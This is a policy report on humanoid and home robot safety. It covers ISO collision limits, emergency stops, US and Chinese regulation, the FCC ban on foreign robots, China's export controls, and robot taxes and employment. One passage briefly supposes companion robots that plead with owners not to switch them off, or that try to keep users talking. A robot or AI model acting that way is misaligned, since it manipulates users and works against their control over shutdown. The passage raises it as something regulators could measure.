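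Engineers need to convert that force into a speed. The 2016 document treats the body as a spring with stiffness *k*. When a robot bumps into someone at speed *v*, the energy available to compress the spring is ½μ*v*². Here μ combines the effective masses of the person (*m*ₕ) and the robot (*m*ᵣ):

μ = *m*ₕ*m*ᵣ / (*m*ₕ + *m*ᵣ)

A spring compressed until it pushes back with force *F* stores *F*²/(2*k*). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

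*v* = *F*/√(μ*k*)

The document gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. It defines the robot's effective mass as half the mass of the moving parts plus the load. An arm with 8 kilograms of moving parts and a 1-kilogram load therefore has an effective mass of 5 kilograms, and μ is 200/45, or 4.44 kilograms. The speed limit is 280/√(4.44 × 25,000), or 0.84 metres per second.

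| What hits what | Robot's effective mass | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with a 1 kg load, hand | 5 kg | 1.40 m/s |
| Arm with a 1 kg load, chest | 5 kg | 0.84 m/s |
| Same arm with a 10 kg load, chest | 14 kg | 0.55 m/s |
| Whole humanoid walking, chest | 60 kg | 0.36 m/s |

Engineers developed the formula for robot arms, so the last row applies it beyond its intended use, but the result suggests why walking robots are difficult. People stroll at more than a metre per second. A 60-kilogram humanoid limited to 0.36 metres per second would take 14 seconds to cross a five-metre room.

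The document limits pressure as well as force. If all 280 newtons passed through one square centimetre of the breastbone, the pressure would exceed the limit of 240 newtons per square centimetre. A robot holding a fork would have to move more slowly than the formula allows, or stay further away.

These numbers are poorly suited to homes. The pressure limits draw on tests in which researchers pressed on healthy adult volunteers until it began to hurt. A blow that only hurts a factory worker could break a frail 85-year-old's rib. The document also gives no permissible value for a bump to the head or face, and a toddler's head is at about the height of a humanoid's hands.

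ISO 13482 is a standard for robots that help people outside factories. It covers mobile servant robots, machines that assist movement and machines that carry people. Designers who follow it must consider the danger of a wrong autonomous decision, which was forward-looking in 2014. But it left numerical limits for children, older people and pregnant women to future editions, and it predates robot foundation models by years. ISO has since worked on a revision that covers service robots more broadly.

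### Why an emergency stop can make a humanoid fall

A red emergency button usually either cuts power to the motors at once or brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Both methods are fine for an arm bolted to the floor, since brakes hold the joints in place. A robot on a wide wheeled base also stays where it is.

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance. Without power, its knees buckle or it topples. A 60-kilogram robot 1.7 metres tall would release about 500 joules if it fell like a pole. The contact limit for the chest corresponds to about 1.6 joules. A real humanoid would fold as it fell, and the floor would absorb much of the energy, but a third of 1% of those 500 joules would exceed the limit if it reached a person's chest.

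The robot could kneel or sit before the power goes off, but it would still be moving while it did so, and it would need a working controller. If someone pressed the button because the controller had failed, the robot may not be able to kneel. It could instead stay powered and stand still, but it might have to take a step to keep its balance, and it could step on the person who pressed the button. Designers can also add padding, lower the robot's centre of mass or use joints that lock without power.

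European law doesn't settle which of these is right, so a company would have to show that its own solution works. The law requires an emergency stop to end the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and a humanoid that collapses on a bystander fails that requirement.

An ISO working group is drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or balance on wheels. Until it is ready, the simplest safe arrangement is to keep people away from these robots, as Agility Robotics did in its early warehouse work by operating its humanoid Digit in an area separate from the staff. That separation isn't practical in a home kitchen, and the draft is for industrial robots, so makers of home humanoids will still lack a standard of their own when it is finished.

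### The United States

No American agency approves the safety of a home robot before it goes on sale, although a robot with Wi-Fi needs federal authorisation for its radio. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall once a product proves dangerous, and companies must report serious defects to it. By law, the commission must rely on voluntary standards when those standards would adequately reduce the risk and most makers follow them.

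The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has long relied on employers' general duty to keep workers safe rather than on a regulation specific to robots. The American version of ISO 10218 is voluntary, although large customers and insurers often insist on it, and an injured worker's lawyer can ask why an employer ignored it. The threat of a lawsuit serves much of the purpose that the CE mark serves in Europe. It encourages caution in companies with money to lose but has less effect on a start-up that may close before a case reaches trial.

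US states have begun to regulate products to which users may become emotionally attached. Since January 2026, a California law has required companies to make clear that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable user might think otherwise. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is artificial. The law could cover a talking home robot, but there is no equivalent federal rule.

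### Cost and enforcement

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that ending double assessment will save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in its first year. That figure is an upper limit, and DIGITALEUROPE lobbies for the technology industry. Still, fixed costs favour large companies. If the duplicated work cost €600,000, a start-up that sells 200 robots would have paid €3,000 per robot, while a company that sells 20,000 would have paid €30. Regulators who want several designs to survive have to keep such costs down. Otherwise, the rules will help the biggest makers lock in their own designs.

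China lets small companies use outside review centres, which can spare them the expense of their own ethics committees. 中国电子报 reports that the government also promises small firms more help with reviews. The weakness of company committees is that a company appoints and pays the people who have to tell it to stop, and the measures require only that it take effective steps to keep the committee independent. It is also too early to say how strictly anyone will apply the measures. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that in May the industry ministry was still setting up regional pilots to find out how review should work in practice.

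The rule against optimising for attachment would be especially hard to enforce. An inspector can measure a robot arm's force with a sensor, but a training goal is hidden in a company's code and data, and the company can give it a harmless-sounding name. Testing the robot's behaviour would be more practical. An inspector could have 100 people say goodbye to the robot and count how often it tries to keep them talking. The count wouldn't prove what the company intended, but it would give the inspector a reason to demand the training records.

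### Do these rules steer development?

Most of the rules let companies build any kind of robot as long as it is safe, and they tend to arrive late. Yang and Guo (2026), in *China introduces a standard framework for humanoid and embodied intelligence*, report that China already had more than 140 humanoid makers and 330 models when the committee released its standards system. Chinese companies are also already taking orders for lifelike humanoids, but ISO's *Design guidelines for biomimetic humanoid agent* describes a project on such robots that is still at an early stage and won't contain detailed requirements.

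The lack of a standard can also steer development by holding one design back. Emergency-stop rules written for machines that remain stable when stopped favour arms and wheeled robots, because a factory owner can buy one and know how to comply. Finishing ISO 25785-1, which covers balancing robots, would remove much of that advantage. The standard should make each humanoid safer, but it would also let many more of them work near people, so it would push development towards balancing robots even if that was not the intention.

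Chinese standard-setters openly aim to speed up the humanoid robot industry. In China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026), two leaders of the technical committee that writes the standards say they hope the standards system will direct research money to core areas and prevent duplicated work. They call safety standards the most urgent need and expect them to accelerate the use of robots by increasing public trust. The founders of the robot makers Unitree and AgiBot are vice-chairs of the committee, so it is unlikely to write standards that make humanoids harder to sell.

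Some of the planned standards go further and define jobs for humanoids. In July 2026 the industry ministry sought comments on technical requirements for humanoids in electrical substations and appliance factories. Tang (2026), in *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots*, reports that wheeled and tracked inspection robots can't reach about 30% of the inspection points in a substation. A humanoid could cover those points. Fixed cameras or a small climbing robot might be cheaper, but a standard written for humanoids doesn't help a power company buy either. Avoiding "redundant" research has a similar drawback. If the committee picks the wrong components to standardise, fewer engineers will work on the alternatives.

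The limits on emotional attachment are different because they could make a profitable product less profitable. UBTech launched a range of lifelike companion robots in June 2026, and Hu reports 13,361 advance orders, compared with 1,079 full-sized industrial humanoids sold in all of 2025. Some of those buyers may back out. But the head of DroidUp, a rival maker, told Hu that language models have made it relatively easy to deploy robots for companionship instead of chores. A robot that mostly talks doesn't need to be good with its hands, so makers have a strong incentive to sell companion robots before ones that do housework.

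A strict standard could weaken that incentive before the companion business becomes too large to change. The effect will depend on how the drafters define "excessive" companionship. ABC Color lists UBTech among the companies helping to write the text. If the drafters define the term by measurable behaviour, such as a robot pleading with its owner not to switch it off, makers will have to change how they train their robots. If the drafters leave it undefined, a maker could probably add the switch and otherwise sell the same robot.

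## Do trade restrictions make robots safer?

Laws and standards usually regulate a robot's design or behaviour. In 2026 the United States and China also began restricting robots by origin and destination, and both governments cited national security.

### The American ban

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from the US market. It did so by adding them to its Covered List, a register of equipment that poses an "unacceptable risk" to national security. Companies need FCC authorisation to import or sell most electronic devices, and products on the list cannot get it. The FCC (2026) explained that the law required it to add the robots because a group of security agencies convened by the White House had sent it a formal determination the day before.

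Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* reproduces the definition, which covers machines that move along the ground, work at a distance from their operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station. They must also have a sensor that perceives their surroundings, a network link of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as navigation or remote operation. Ordinary Wi-Fi is much faster than that minimum speed, so the ban covers humanoids, robot dogs, warehouse carriers and most robot vacuum cleaners. It excludes fixed industrial arms, medical devices, road vehicles, trains, underwater vehicles and drones, though the FCC had already listed foreign drones.

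The ban applies regardless of the maker's nationality. A robot is exempt if it is made in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that parts from allied countries count as foreign.

Replacing Chinese parts with more expensive ones from another foreign country makes the 65% test harder to pass. UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that in 2025 a humanoid's actuators, the motor units that move its joints, cost about $22,000 from China and $58,000 from elsewhere. If an American company uses the Chinese set and buys everything else in the US, its American parts must cost more than about $41,000 to pass the test. If it switches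 to a $58,000 set from Japan, they must cost more than about $108,000.

The ban has large exemptions. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), it doesn't affect robots people already own, models the agency authorised earlier, or purchases by the federal government. Makers can also apply to the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, for a "conditional approval". They have until 1 January 2028 and must submit a plan to move production to the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment.

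The department soon began granting these approvals. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) names seven robot makers that had one by late October, none of them based in China. They include Sweden's Husqvarna, which makes robotic lawn mowers, India's ANSCER and South Korea's T-Robotics. Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) reports that by late November 71 companies had approvals for robots, drones, routers or power inverters, and had together promised to invest $4.4 billion.

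Wider restrictions may follow. On 28 October President Trump declared that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threaten national security. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) explains that the declaration imposed no tariffs or quotas, but that the president may impose them after trade talks. Officials must report on those talks by about 26 April 2027.

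### Why the agencies wanted it

The security agencies gave two reasons for the ban. One is that someone could use foreign robots to spy on Americans or take control of the machines. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes three incidents that the agencies cited:

- In early 2026 a flaw let outsiders reach thousands of household robots around the world, including their cameras, microphones and maps of people's homes.
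- In September 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could take over a robot and use it to look for others nearby. Press reports identified the robots as Unitree's.
- In April 2025 a report described a possible built-in back door in foreign robot dogs that gave remote access to the camera and full control of the machine.

The security firm Alias Robotics reports in *Our research on humanoid robot security made it to the U.S. Senate* that a Unitree humanoid kept sending operating data to a remote server without clear notice to its user. Some members of Congress suspect more than carelessness. In a May 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) alleged that Unitree, which had promised in 2022 not to arm its robots, had ties to institutions linked to the Chinese military.

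The other reason is dependence on foreign suppliers. The agencies called advanced robots critical to defence and to rebuilding American industry, but the incidents in K&L Gates' account all concern hacking rather than a supplier cutting off deliveries. Still, The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) reports that Chinese firms shipped 97% of the world's humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026. Four months after the ban, China showed how it could use that position by curbing humanoid exports.

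### China's export licences

From 29 December 2026, Chinese companies will need a licence to export certain legged robots. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026) sets out the criteria, and a robot that meets any one of them needs a licence:

| Feature | Robot with feet | Robot with wheels on its legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg with batteries, or 65 kg without | Same |
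| Working temperature | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | Same |
| Communication | Radio or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Jump length | 60 cm | 100 cm |
| Obstacle height | 30 cm | 80 cm |

In the Chinese text, which IT之家 reprinted, the communication criterion uses a word that normally means a radio set. A broader reading that included Wi-Fi, which is a kind of radio, would cover almost every robot.

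China's commerce ministry says the robots it has placed under export controls have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Two-legged robots are exempt unless they can be combined into a machine that the controls cover. AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* quotes Rui Ma, an analyst who thinks robot dogs are usually steadier and more mobile outdoors than humanoids. That makes the exemption reasonable for now, but Reuters's *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) reports that China's defence industry is speeding up its research on humanoids.

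The controls on parts and knowledge are harder to explain as a way to keep robots from foreign armies. They cover powerful joints for the restricted robots, but also four kinds of software and ten kinds of technology designed for legged robots of any type, including training systems and dexterous hands. A foreign start-up would therefore need a licence to buy software for training its own humanoid, even though a foreign army could buy a finished Chinese humanoid without one. This suggests that the Chinese government also wants to protect its industry's lead.

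An export licence lets officials ask who will use a robot. Mondaq's *China Imposes Export Controls On Lithium-batteries And Artificial Graphite Anode Materials* explains that applicants for this kind of licence must document the end user and the intended use. Officials can then refuse the licence if the end user is an army or a competitor.

China used similar controls for drones in 2023. The commerce ministry's notice also banned the export of any drone, however small, if the exporter knew or should have known that it was for military purposes. The announcement on legged robots has no such clause. Despite the ban, both armies in Ukraine kept using Chinese drones and parts, so licences alone probably won't keep small robot dogs off battlefields.

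### Is origin a good guide to security?

The incidents behind the American ban involved Chinese products, but the ban also covers robots from Japan, South Korea and Germany, as SoylentNews (2026) notes in a repost of an Ars Technica article. The incidents also don't show that Chinese robots are worse than others. Unitree's machines are cheap and common, so researchers examine them more often and will find more of their flaws. A fair comparison would need the same tests on American robots, which the ban doesn't require.

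An American-made robot that passes the cost test needs no security review under the ban, no matter who wrote its software. A company could design a robot in China, assemble it in Texas from mostly American parts and load it with Chinese software, and the ban wouldn't apply. But a foreign gearbox with no electronics counts against a robot in proportion to its price.

Suppose companies want to launch 80 foreign robot models and 20 American ones, and 30% of the foreign models and 20% of the American ones have a serious flaw. A ban on the foreign models would leave 20 on the market, of which four, or 20%, are flawed. A test of all 100 models that catches three quarters of the flawed ones would leave 79, of which seven, or about 9%, are flawed. If buyers end up with the same number of robots either way, the test protects them better, even though the foreign robots in this example are worse.

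The ban also does little about robots already in the country. Sehgal, a security specialist, told ClearanceJobs that existing machines have the same weaknesses as the banned ones, and called the ban "a procurement policy dressed up as a security measure". Companies can keep selling older models with known flaws if the FCC authorised them in time.

The ban could have made those robots less secure. The FCC's rules forbid changes to equipment on the Covered List, and Sidley explains that without a waiver, foreign robots could not have received even minor security patches. The FCC granted a waiver the same day, and it lasts until at least 1 January 2029. If it then lapses, makers may be unable to fix robots that people still own. The waiver doesn't cover hardware, so replacing a vulnerable chip needs separate permission.

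A newer American rule is better targeted because it covers parts that can run malicious code. *Covered List Roundup*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that since 13 October the FCC has refused to authorise devices with processing components from certain companies on the Covered List, wherever the device was built. The FCC has already blocked two products that contained chips from a Huawei subsidiary. But the list the FCC published in July did not name Unitree.

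Conditional approvals could have introduced a proper security test, but K&L Gates thinks the process looks more like a commitment to manufacture in America than a technical audit. Applicants do have to disclose their suppliers and ownership, and the department considers security risks. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026) reports that approvals without an end date remain valid as long as the company follows its production plan and the products pass updated vetting. Nobody outside the government can tell how thorough that vetting is.

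### What university laboratories lose

American laboratories use Unitree humanoids for work such as experimental robotic surgery, mainly because the robots are cheap. Alias Robotics puts the price of the one it studied at under $20,000. A set of actuators from outside China costs almost three times as much as that whole robot, based on Morgan Stanley's figures.

For now, laboratories can keep buying the older models, and Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out* reports that robots imported purely for research are exempt. So the loss will start small and grow as the older models fall behind. The loss could come sooner, because the FCC has proposed cutting the research import allowance from 4,000 robots to 40. If that limit applies to each importer, a university that orders five a year could manage, but a dealer that supplies 200 laboratories could not.

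Trade restrictions would also hinder safety research. Researchers found the flaws in Unitree's robots by examining the machines, and PAISI has noted that people who want to do safety research already have too few robots. American researchers would also find it harder to inspect the newest Chinese models, which will still be in use in other countries. Exempting accredited laboratories that keep the robots off sensitive networks would avoid most of this harm at little risk.

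### Does rivalry leave less room for caution?

Nobody seems to have measured whether competition between the United States and China makes robots less safe, but political pressure favors speed. A witness quoted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing Testimony* (2026) warned that without more attention to deployment, the United States "risks falling behind and never catching up". Companies seeking conditional approval must also submit plans with figures for jobs and factory floor area, which rewards fast growth.

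The law firm Han Kun (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry answered the American ban with countermeasures. American start-ups need both Chinese joints, which Beijing may now withhold, and American joints, which hardly anyone makes. Founders told reporters that reaching 65% is nearly impossible at present, and that employees have flown parts from China in their luggage. A small company under this pressure will probably spend less time on safety tests.

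The ban could also ease price pressure on some companies. Agility Robotics welcomed it as protection from cheaper Chinese rivals. A maker that doesn't have to match Unitree's prices can better afford padding, spare sensors and long trials, though nothing in the ban requires it to spend the money that way.

Separation could also provide some of the protection of diverse designs, as long as American and Chinese robots run unrelated software. But if only two or three companies can meet the American threshold, robots in the United States could become more alike.

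### The case for the ban

Supporters can accept most of these objections and still defend the ban, because depending on a rival's networked machines is dangerous even if the machines have no flaws. The manufacturer can change a robot's software after the sale, and China's National Intelligence Law requires companies to help with the state's intelligence work. In a war over Taiwan, Beijing could order a manufacturer to switch off its robots in American warehouses, without having to hack them.

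Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* also argues that refusing foreign humanoids now costs far less than replacing them in ten years, because few humanoids are at work in the United States yet. The government acted before foreign robots became embedded in homes and factories. It acted later with telephone networks, and Congress has had to provide about $5 billion to help American carriers remove Huawei and ZTE equipment.

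This is a strong argument for restricting robots that a rival government could control, but a weak one for restricting Swedish lawn mowers. The United States already has a narrower rule for connected cars. It applies to vehicles and parts with links to China or Russia, and phases in the restrictions by model year so that manufacturers can adapt. A similar rule for robots would address remote control by a rival while letting American companies buy Japanese motors without failing a cost test.

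The argument from dependence also applies to parts. Tesla uses many Chinese components in its Optimus humanoid, and the ban lets foreign parts make up just under 35% of a robot's component cost. China's new licences could therefore stop production of a robot that counts as American.

### One test for robots of every origin

The alternative is to make every robot pass the same security test. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to this. From December 2027, it will require both European and foreign makers of connected products to design them securely, fix vulnerabilities and provide updates for a stated period. Most makers will assess their own products, so the law's effect will depend on how often authorities check them.

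| Danger | US ban on new foreign models | One security test for all |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental flaw in a foreign robot | Keeps new models out but leaves older ones on sale | Catches it if testers find it |
| Accidental flaw in an American robot | No effect | Catches it if testers find it |
| Harmful update ordered by a rival government | Prevents it in most new models | Little effect |
| Rival stops supplying parts | Encourages local production, slowly | No effect |

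A common test would probably have caught the household-robot flaw and the Unitree takeover, since outside researchers found such weaknesses without the makers' help. But it could miss a back door that a maker had hidden carefully, so the best policy would combine the test with a narrow rule on who may control updates, such as requiring an independent American company to approve and deliver software for Chinese robots. Reviewing every update would be slow and expensive, and a ban would still be simpler for robots in power stations or military bases.

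Neither rule would give American makers another source of motors. To provide one, the government would have to help pay for factories or count parts from its allies towards the 65%.

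## Can robotics be steered toward helping workers rather than replacing them?

Trade restrictions influence where companies make robots, but a robot can eliminate a job just as easily wherever it is made. Some economists think governments could influence the effect on jobs by changing taxes, research funding and how much say workers have over new machines. Others would let firms automate as they like and help the people who lose out.

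### Three effects on jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, describe production as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. When robots take over a task, the firm needs fewer people to make the same amount, which is the displacement effect. But production also becomes cheaper, so the firm can sell more and its customers have more to spend elsewhere. This productivity effect raises demand for the tasks that people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, add a reinstatement effect, which occurs when firms create new tasks that people do better than machines.

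Suppose a warehouse employs 80 people and robots take over a tenth of their work. It then needs only 72 people to fill the same number of orders. If lower prices bring in 15% more orders, it needs about 83 people and has to hire. If orders rise by only 1%, it needs about 73, and the other seven people must find new kinds of work or jobs elsewhere.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call the second case so-so automation, which replaces workers but raises productivity only slightly. So a robot that is barely good enough to replace people can be worse for them than an excellent one. A common example is the self-checkout till, which takes over the cashier's work without doing it much better. The Tax Foundation objects in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* that this example leaves out whatever useful work the cashiers do next.

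General-purpose robots could fall into this category for some years if employers buy slow, unreliable machines because they are slightly cheaper than staff. They could also weaken the reinstatement effect. A welding arm can't do the new job of maintaining welding arms, but a robot that learns from instructions might eventually do many of the new tasks too.

The balance seems to have shifted against workers before such robots arrived. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over three decades to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. Korinek, in *Korinek Memo on Steering Progress*, thinks recent automation has been more strongly labour-saving than the Industrial Revolution, which greatly raised wages in the long run.

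### How taxes favour robots

A firm automates a task when a robot costs less than a worker after tax. Suppose that before tax, a task costs $21 with a robot and $20 with a worker. If the tax is 5% on the robot and 25% on the worker, the firm pays $22.05 for the robot or $25 for the worker, so it chooses the robot and saves $2.95. The government collects $1.05 instead of $5, or $3.95 less. Together, the firm and the government lose $1, because the robot uses $1 more in resources to do the same job. The loss is larger if the worker stays unemployed.

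In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate an effective tax of 25.5% to 33.5% on labour. For software and equipment, they estimate about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. These rates are close to the American averages in Brown's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management.

About half of the fall in the equipment rate came from more generous write-offs. A company that buys a $100,000 robot and pays a 21% profit tax saves $21,000 if it can deduct the full price immediately. If it has to spread the deduction evenly over ten years and discounts future money at 7% a year, the saving is worth about $14,750 today, over $6,000 less. Companies that borrow to buy the robot can also deduct the interest, which can push the effective tax below zero. Congress made full immediate write-offs permanent in 2025.

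The worked example exaggerates the effect of a higher tax on equipment. It applies 5% to the robot's whole cost, but the estimated rate applies only to the investor's return, which might be $3 of the $21. Raising that rate to 25% would add less than a dollar to the cost of the task, so the robot would still cost less than the $25 worker. Cutting the tax on the worker would narrow the gap more than raising the tax on the robot.

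Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, nearly the reverse of the current pattern. In their model, moving to those rates raises employment by 4%, or more than six million jobs in a workforce of 160 million. The gain in welfare is much smaller, equivalent to 0.38% of consumption, because most of the tasks that would return to people are ones robots do almost as cheaply.

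The effect of raising taxes on machinery depends on how strongly investment responds to tax. BloombergQuint's *To Protect Good Jobs, End Tax Breaks for Job-Killing Technology* summarises the usual case for taxing capital lightly, which is that high taxes discourage investment but have little effect on how much people work. Acemoglu and his co-authors reply that capital and labour respond to tax about equally. ITIF (2020), an American think tank that favours rapid innovation, rejects their analysis and expects higher taxes on machinery to slow wage growth significantly.

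Some evidence that Acemoglu and colleagues cite supports their critics. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato compared American counties whose industries benefited a lot from faster write-offs with those that benefited little. Employment rose 2% more in the first group, and wages did not change. This evidence is not conclusive, because some of those jobs may have moved from other counties, and the write-offs covered all kinds of equipment, much of which does not replace workers. But it is a good reason to distinguish a tax on automation from a tax on machines in general.

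### What industrial robots did to jobs

The effect of robots on jobs is hard to measure because a struggling factory may buy robots and dismiss staff for the same reason. Acemoglu and Restrepo addressed this problem by predicting each American area's exposure to robots from the industries it had before robots spread and how quickly the same industries adopted robots in Europe. They then compared employment and wages across areas between 1990 and 2007.

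Each additional robot per thousand workers lowered local wages by 0.77% and the share of local people in work by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot. The national loss was smaller, at about 3.3 jobs per robot, because other areas gained from cheaper goods and shared profits. The local figure is more reliable, since the national figure also depends on a model of how areas trade with each other. The areas that later got the most robots had not been declining unusually before 1990, and other kinds of machinery showed no similar effect on jobs.

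*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to 402 German regions and found no overall job loss.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1990–2007 | 1994–2014 |
| Jobs per additional robot | About 3.3 fewer nationally | 1.7 fewer in manufacturing, about 2 more in other sectors |
| Effect outside manufacturing | Fewer jobs in construction, retail and personal services | More jobs, mainly in services to other businesses |
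| Average wages | 0.42% lower nationally per additional robot per thousand workers | No clear change |

One likely reason for the difference is that German factories mostly kept their existing staff, many of whom moved to different and usually better-paid occupations in the same plant. Because robots did not cause mass layoffs, local shops kept their customers. The growth in service jobs also came mainly from robots in the car industry, and German carmakers export a great deal. Firms that used robots to win foreign orders could buy more from local software, security and cleaning companies.

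The German averages hide some losses. About half of the manufacturing jobs lost were ones that young people would otherwise have taken, though more of these young people went to university and many found work in services. Existing workers who stayed at their plant earned more, but those who had to leave lost a lot of income. The averages are also imprecise, and the wider of the study's two margins of error includes a net loss as large as the American one.

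Research on individual firms can mislead in a similar way. Dauth and colleagues cite a study of Spanish firms that created jobs after buying robots. Those firms may have taken business from rivals that then cut jobs, so their growth doesn't show that robots raised employment overall.

These findings are hard to apply to general-purpose robots. Both the American and German studies count industrial robots, and their data end long before robot foundation models existed. A later German study, which 190researchblog describes in *Training or Retiring?*, examines how workers adjust to automation and trade, but it covers only 1994 to 2014. There seem to be no comparable estimates for humanoids yet. If each of the roughly 15,000 humanoids sold in 2025 had displaced three workers, the loss of 45,000 jobs worldwide would be far too small to detect in employment statistics.

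### Taxing robots

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed a robot tax in 2017 and returned to the idea in August 2026. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, reports that Gates wants to tax both robots and the use of AI models, to slow automation a little and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. In September he suggested treating a unit of labour the same way whether a person or a machine supplies it, according to The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026).

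Such a tax could be substantial. American payroll taxes come to 15.3% of most wages, counting both the employer's and the worker's share. At that rate, a firm that replaced someone earning $50,000 with a robot would owe $7,650 a year, almost a third of the $24,000 or so that makers received per humanoid in 2025. But the tax office would have to decide how much labour the robot supplies. A robot that works at half a person's speed for 20 hours a day could count as one worker or more, depending on how much of that work the firm would have paid a person to do.

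Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called Gates's original idea "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans of New York University warned that a robot tax could reduce hiring and wages where robots and workers complement each other. Gates acknowledges that the tax would cause some inefficiency, but thinks a society that innovates this quickly can tolerate it to keep people in work.

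Governments have done little so far. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax when it passed its 2017 resolution on robotics. That year, South Korea decided to cut its tax relief for companies that invest in automation by up to two percentage points. The press called this the world's first robot tax, although it only reduced a subsidy. On a robot costing 100 million won, the cut was worth at most 2 million won, which would change few decisions.

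Economists who support a robot tax tend to want a limited one. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2020), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, conclude that governments should tax robots only until today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupations, have retired. In their model, younger people can choose other work, so keeping the tax longer would make production less efficient without protecting anyone who can't switch. If the youngest of today's routine workers were 40 and retired at 67, the tax would last 27 years. This reasoning assumes that young people can tell which occupations are safe, which is much harder if general-purpose robots keep learning new jobs.

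Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning also find that concern for the people who lose out can justify taxing robots. But they show that the best tax rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises. A government therefore can't assume that it should raise the tax when robots and inequality increase.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a narrower tax, meant to raise employment rather than redistribute income. It would apply only to machines in tasks where people still have a comparative advantage. If a factory replaces an old welding robot with a better one, nobody loses a job, and the cheaper output may help the staff who do the remaining tasks. The tax would not apply to that purchase, but it would discourage the factory from buying a robot that only slightly outperforms a person. With other taxes unchanged, the best rate in their model is 10.15%, which raises employment by 1.14%.

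A tax at that rate would prevent automation only where robots are slightly cheaper than workers. In the earlier example, it would raise the robot's cost from $22.05 to about $24.29, still below the worker's $25. If the robot cost $23 before tax, the firm would keep the worker.

Governments could also remove automation's existing tax advantage without creating a new tax. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* highlights less generous immediate write-offs as one way to do this. Lower payroll taxes would also help by making all workers cheaper to employ, and they wouldn't require a definition of "robot". However, the government would have to raise the lost revenue elsewhere.

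### Changing what gets invented

Taxes affect which robots firms buy, and therefore which ones engineers develop. *Steering Technological Progress*, by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz (2021), examines how governments could influence invention more directly. It models a government that can't simply give money to poorer people but can choose among technologies. The government accepts some loss of output if a technology raises the income of workers who need it most.

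In their model, an invention is more worth backing if it raises demand for labour, especially low-paid labour, or lowers the price of things that poorer people buy. It also helps if customers buy much more when the price falls. Cheaper home care, for example, might attract many families who now go without, so care workers could become more productive and still keep their jobs. Cheaper laundry probably wouldn't persuade people to wash many more clothes.

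Korinek and Stiglitz contrast satellite navigation, which lets people without local knowledge work as drivers, with self-driving cars, which may replace drivers. But navigation also makes experienced drivers easier to replace, so a tool that helps people enter an occupation can lower the pay of those already in it. Korinek and Stiglitz recognise this general problem and show that firms facing workers with bargaining power will choose technologies that weaken that power, even if those technologies are somewhat less efficient.

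Public research funding is one of the more practical ways to act on these criteria, since governments already pay for much of the research. Acemoglu and colleagues find a case for redirecting invention even when taxes are ideal, because work on automation displaces work on inventions that would help workers more. A funder could, for example, favour lifting aids, remote-controlled tools for dangerous jobs, and robots that a nurse or builder can direct without programming.

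A robot labelled "assists workers" can still lead to cuts in their hours. Suppose a care home does 30 lifts a day, each taking two workers ten minutes, and a powered sling lets one worker do the same lift alone in the same time. The sling assists that worker and saves the home five hours of labour a day. If residents have been waiting for attention, the manager may use the time for them. If the home is short of money, the manager may cut the hours instead. A funder who chooses to support the sling does not control that decision.

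### Giving workers a say

Workers can influence whether robots help or replace them if they have a say in how employers use the technology. German employers must discuss planned machinery and working methods with the works council, a body elected by staff. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that unions and works councils use research like theirs to press for technology that benefits their members.

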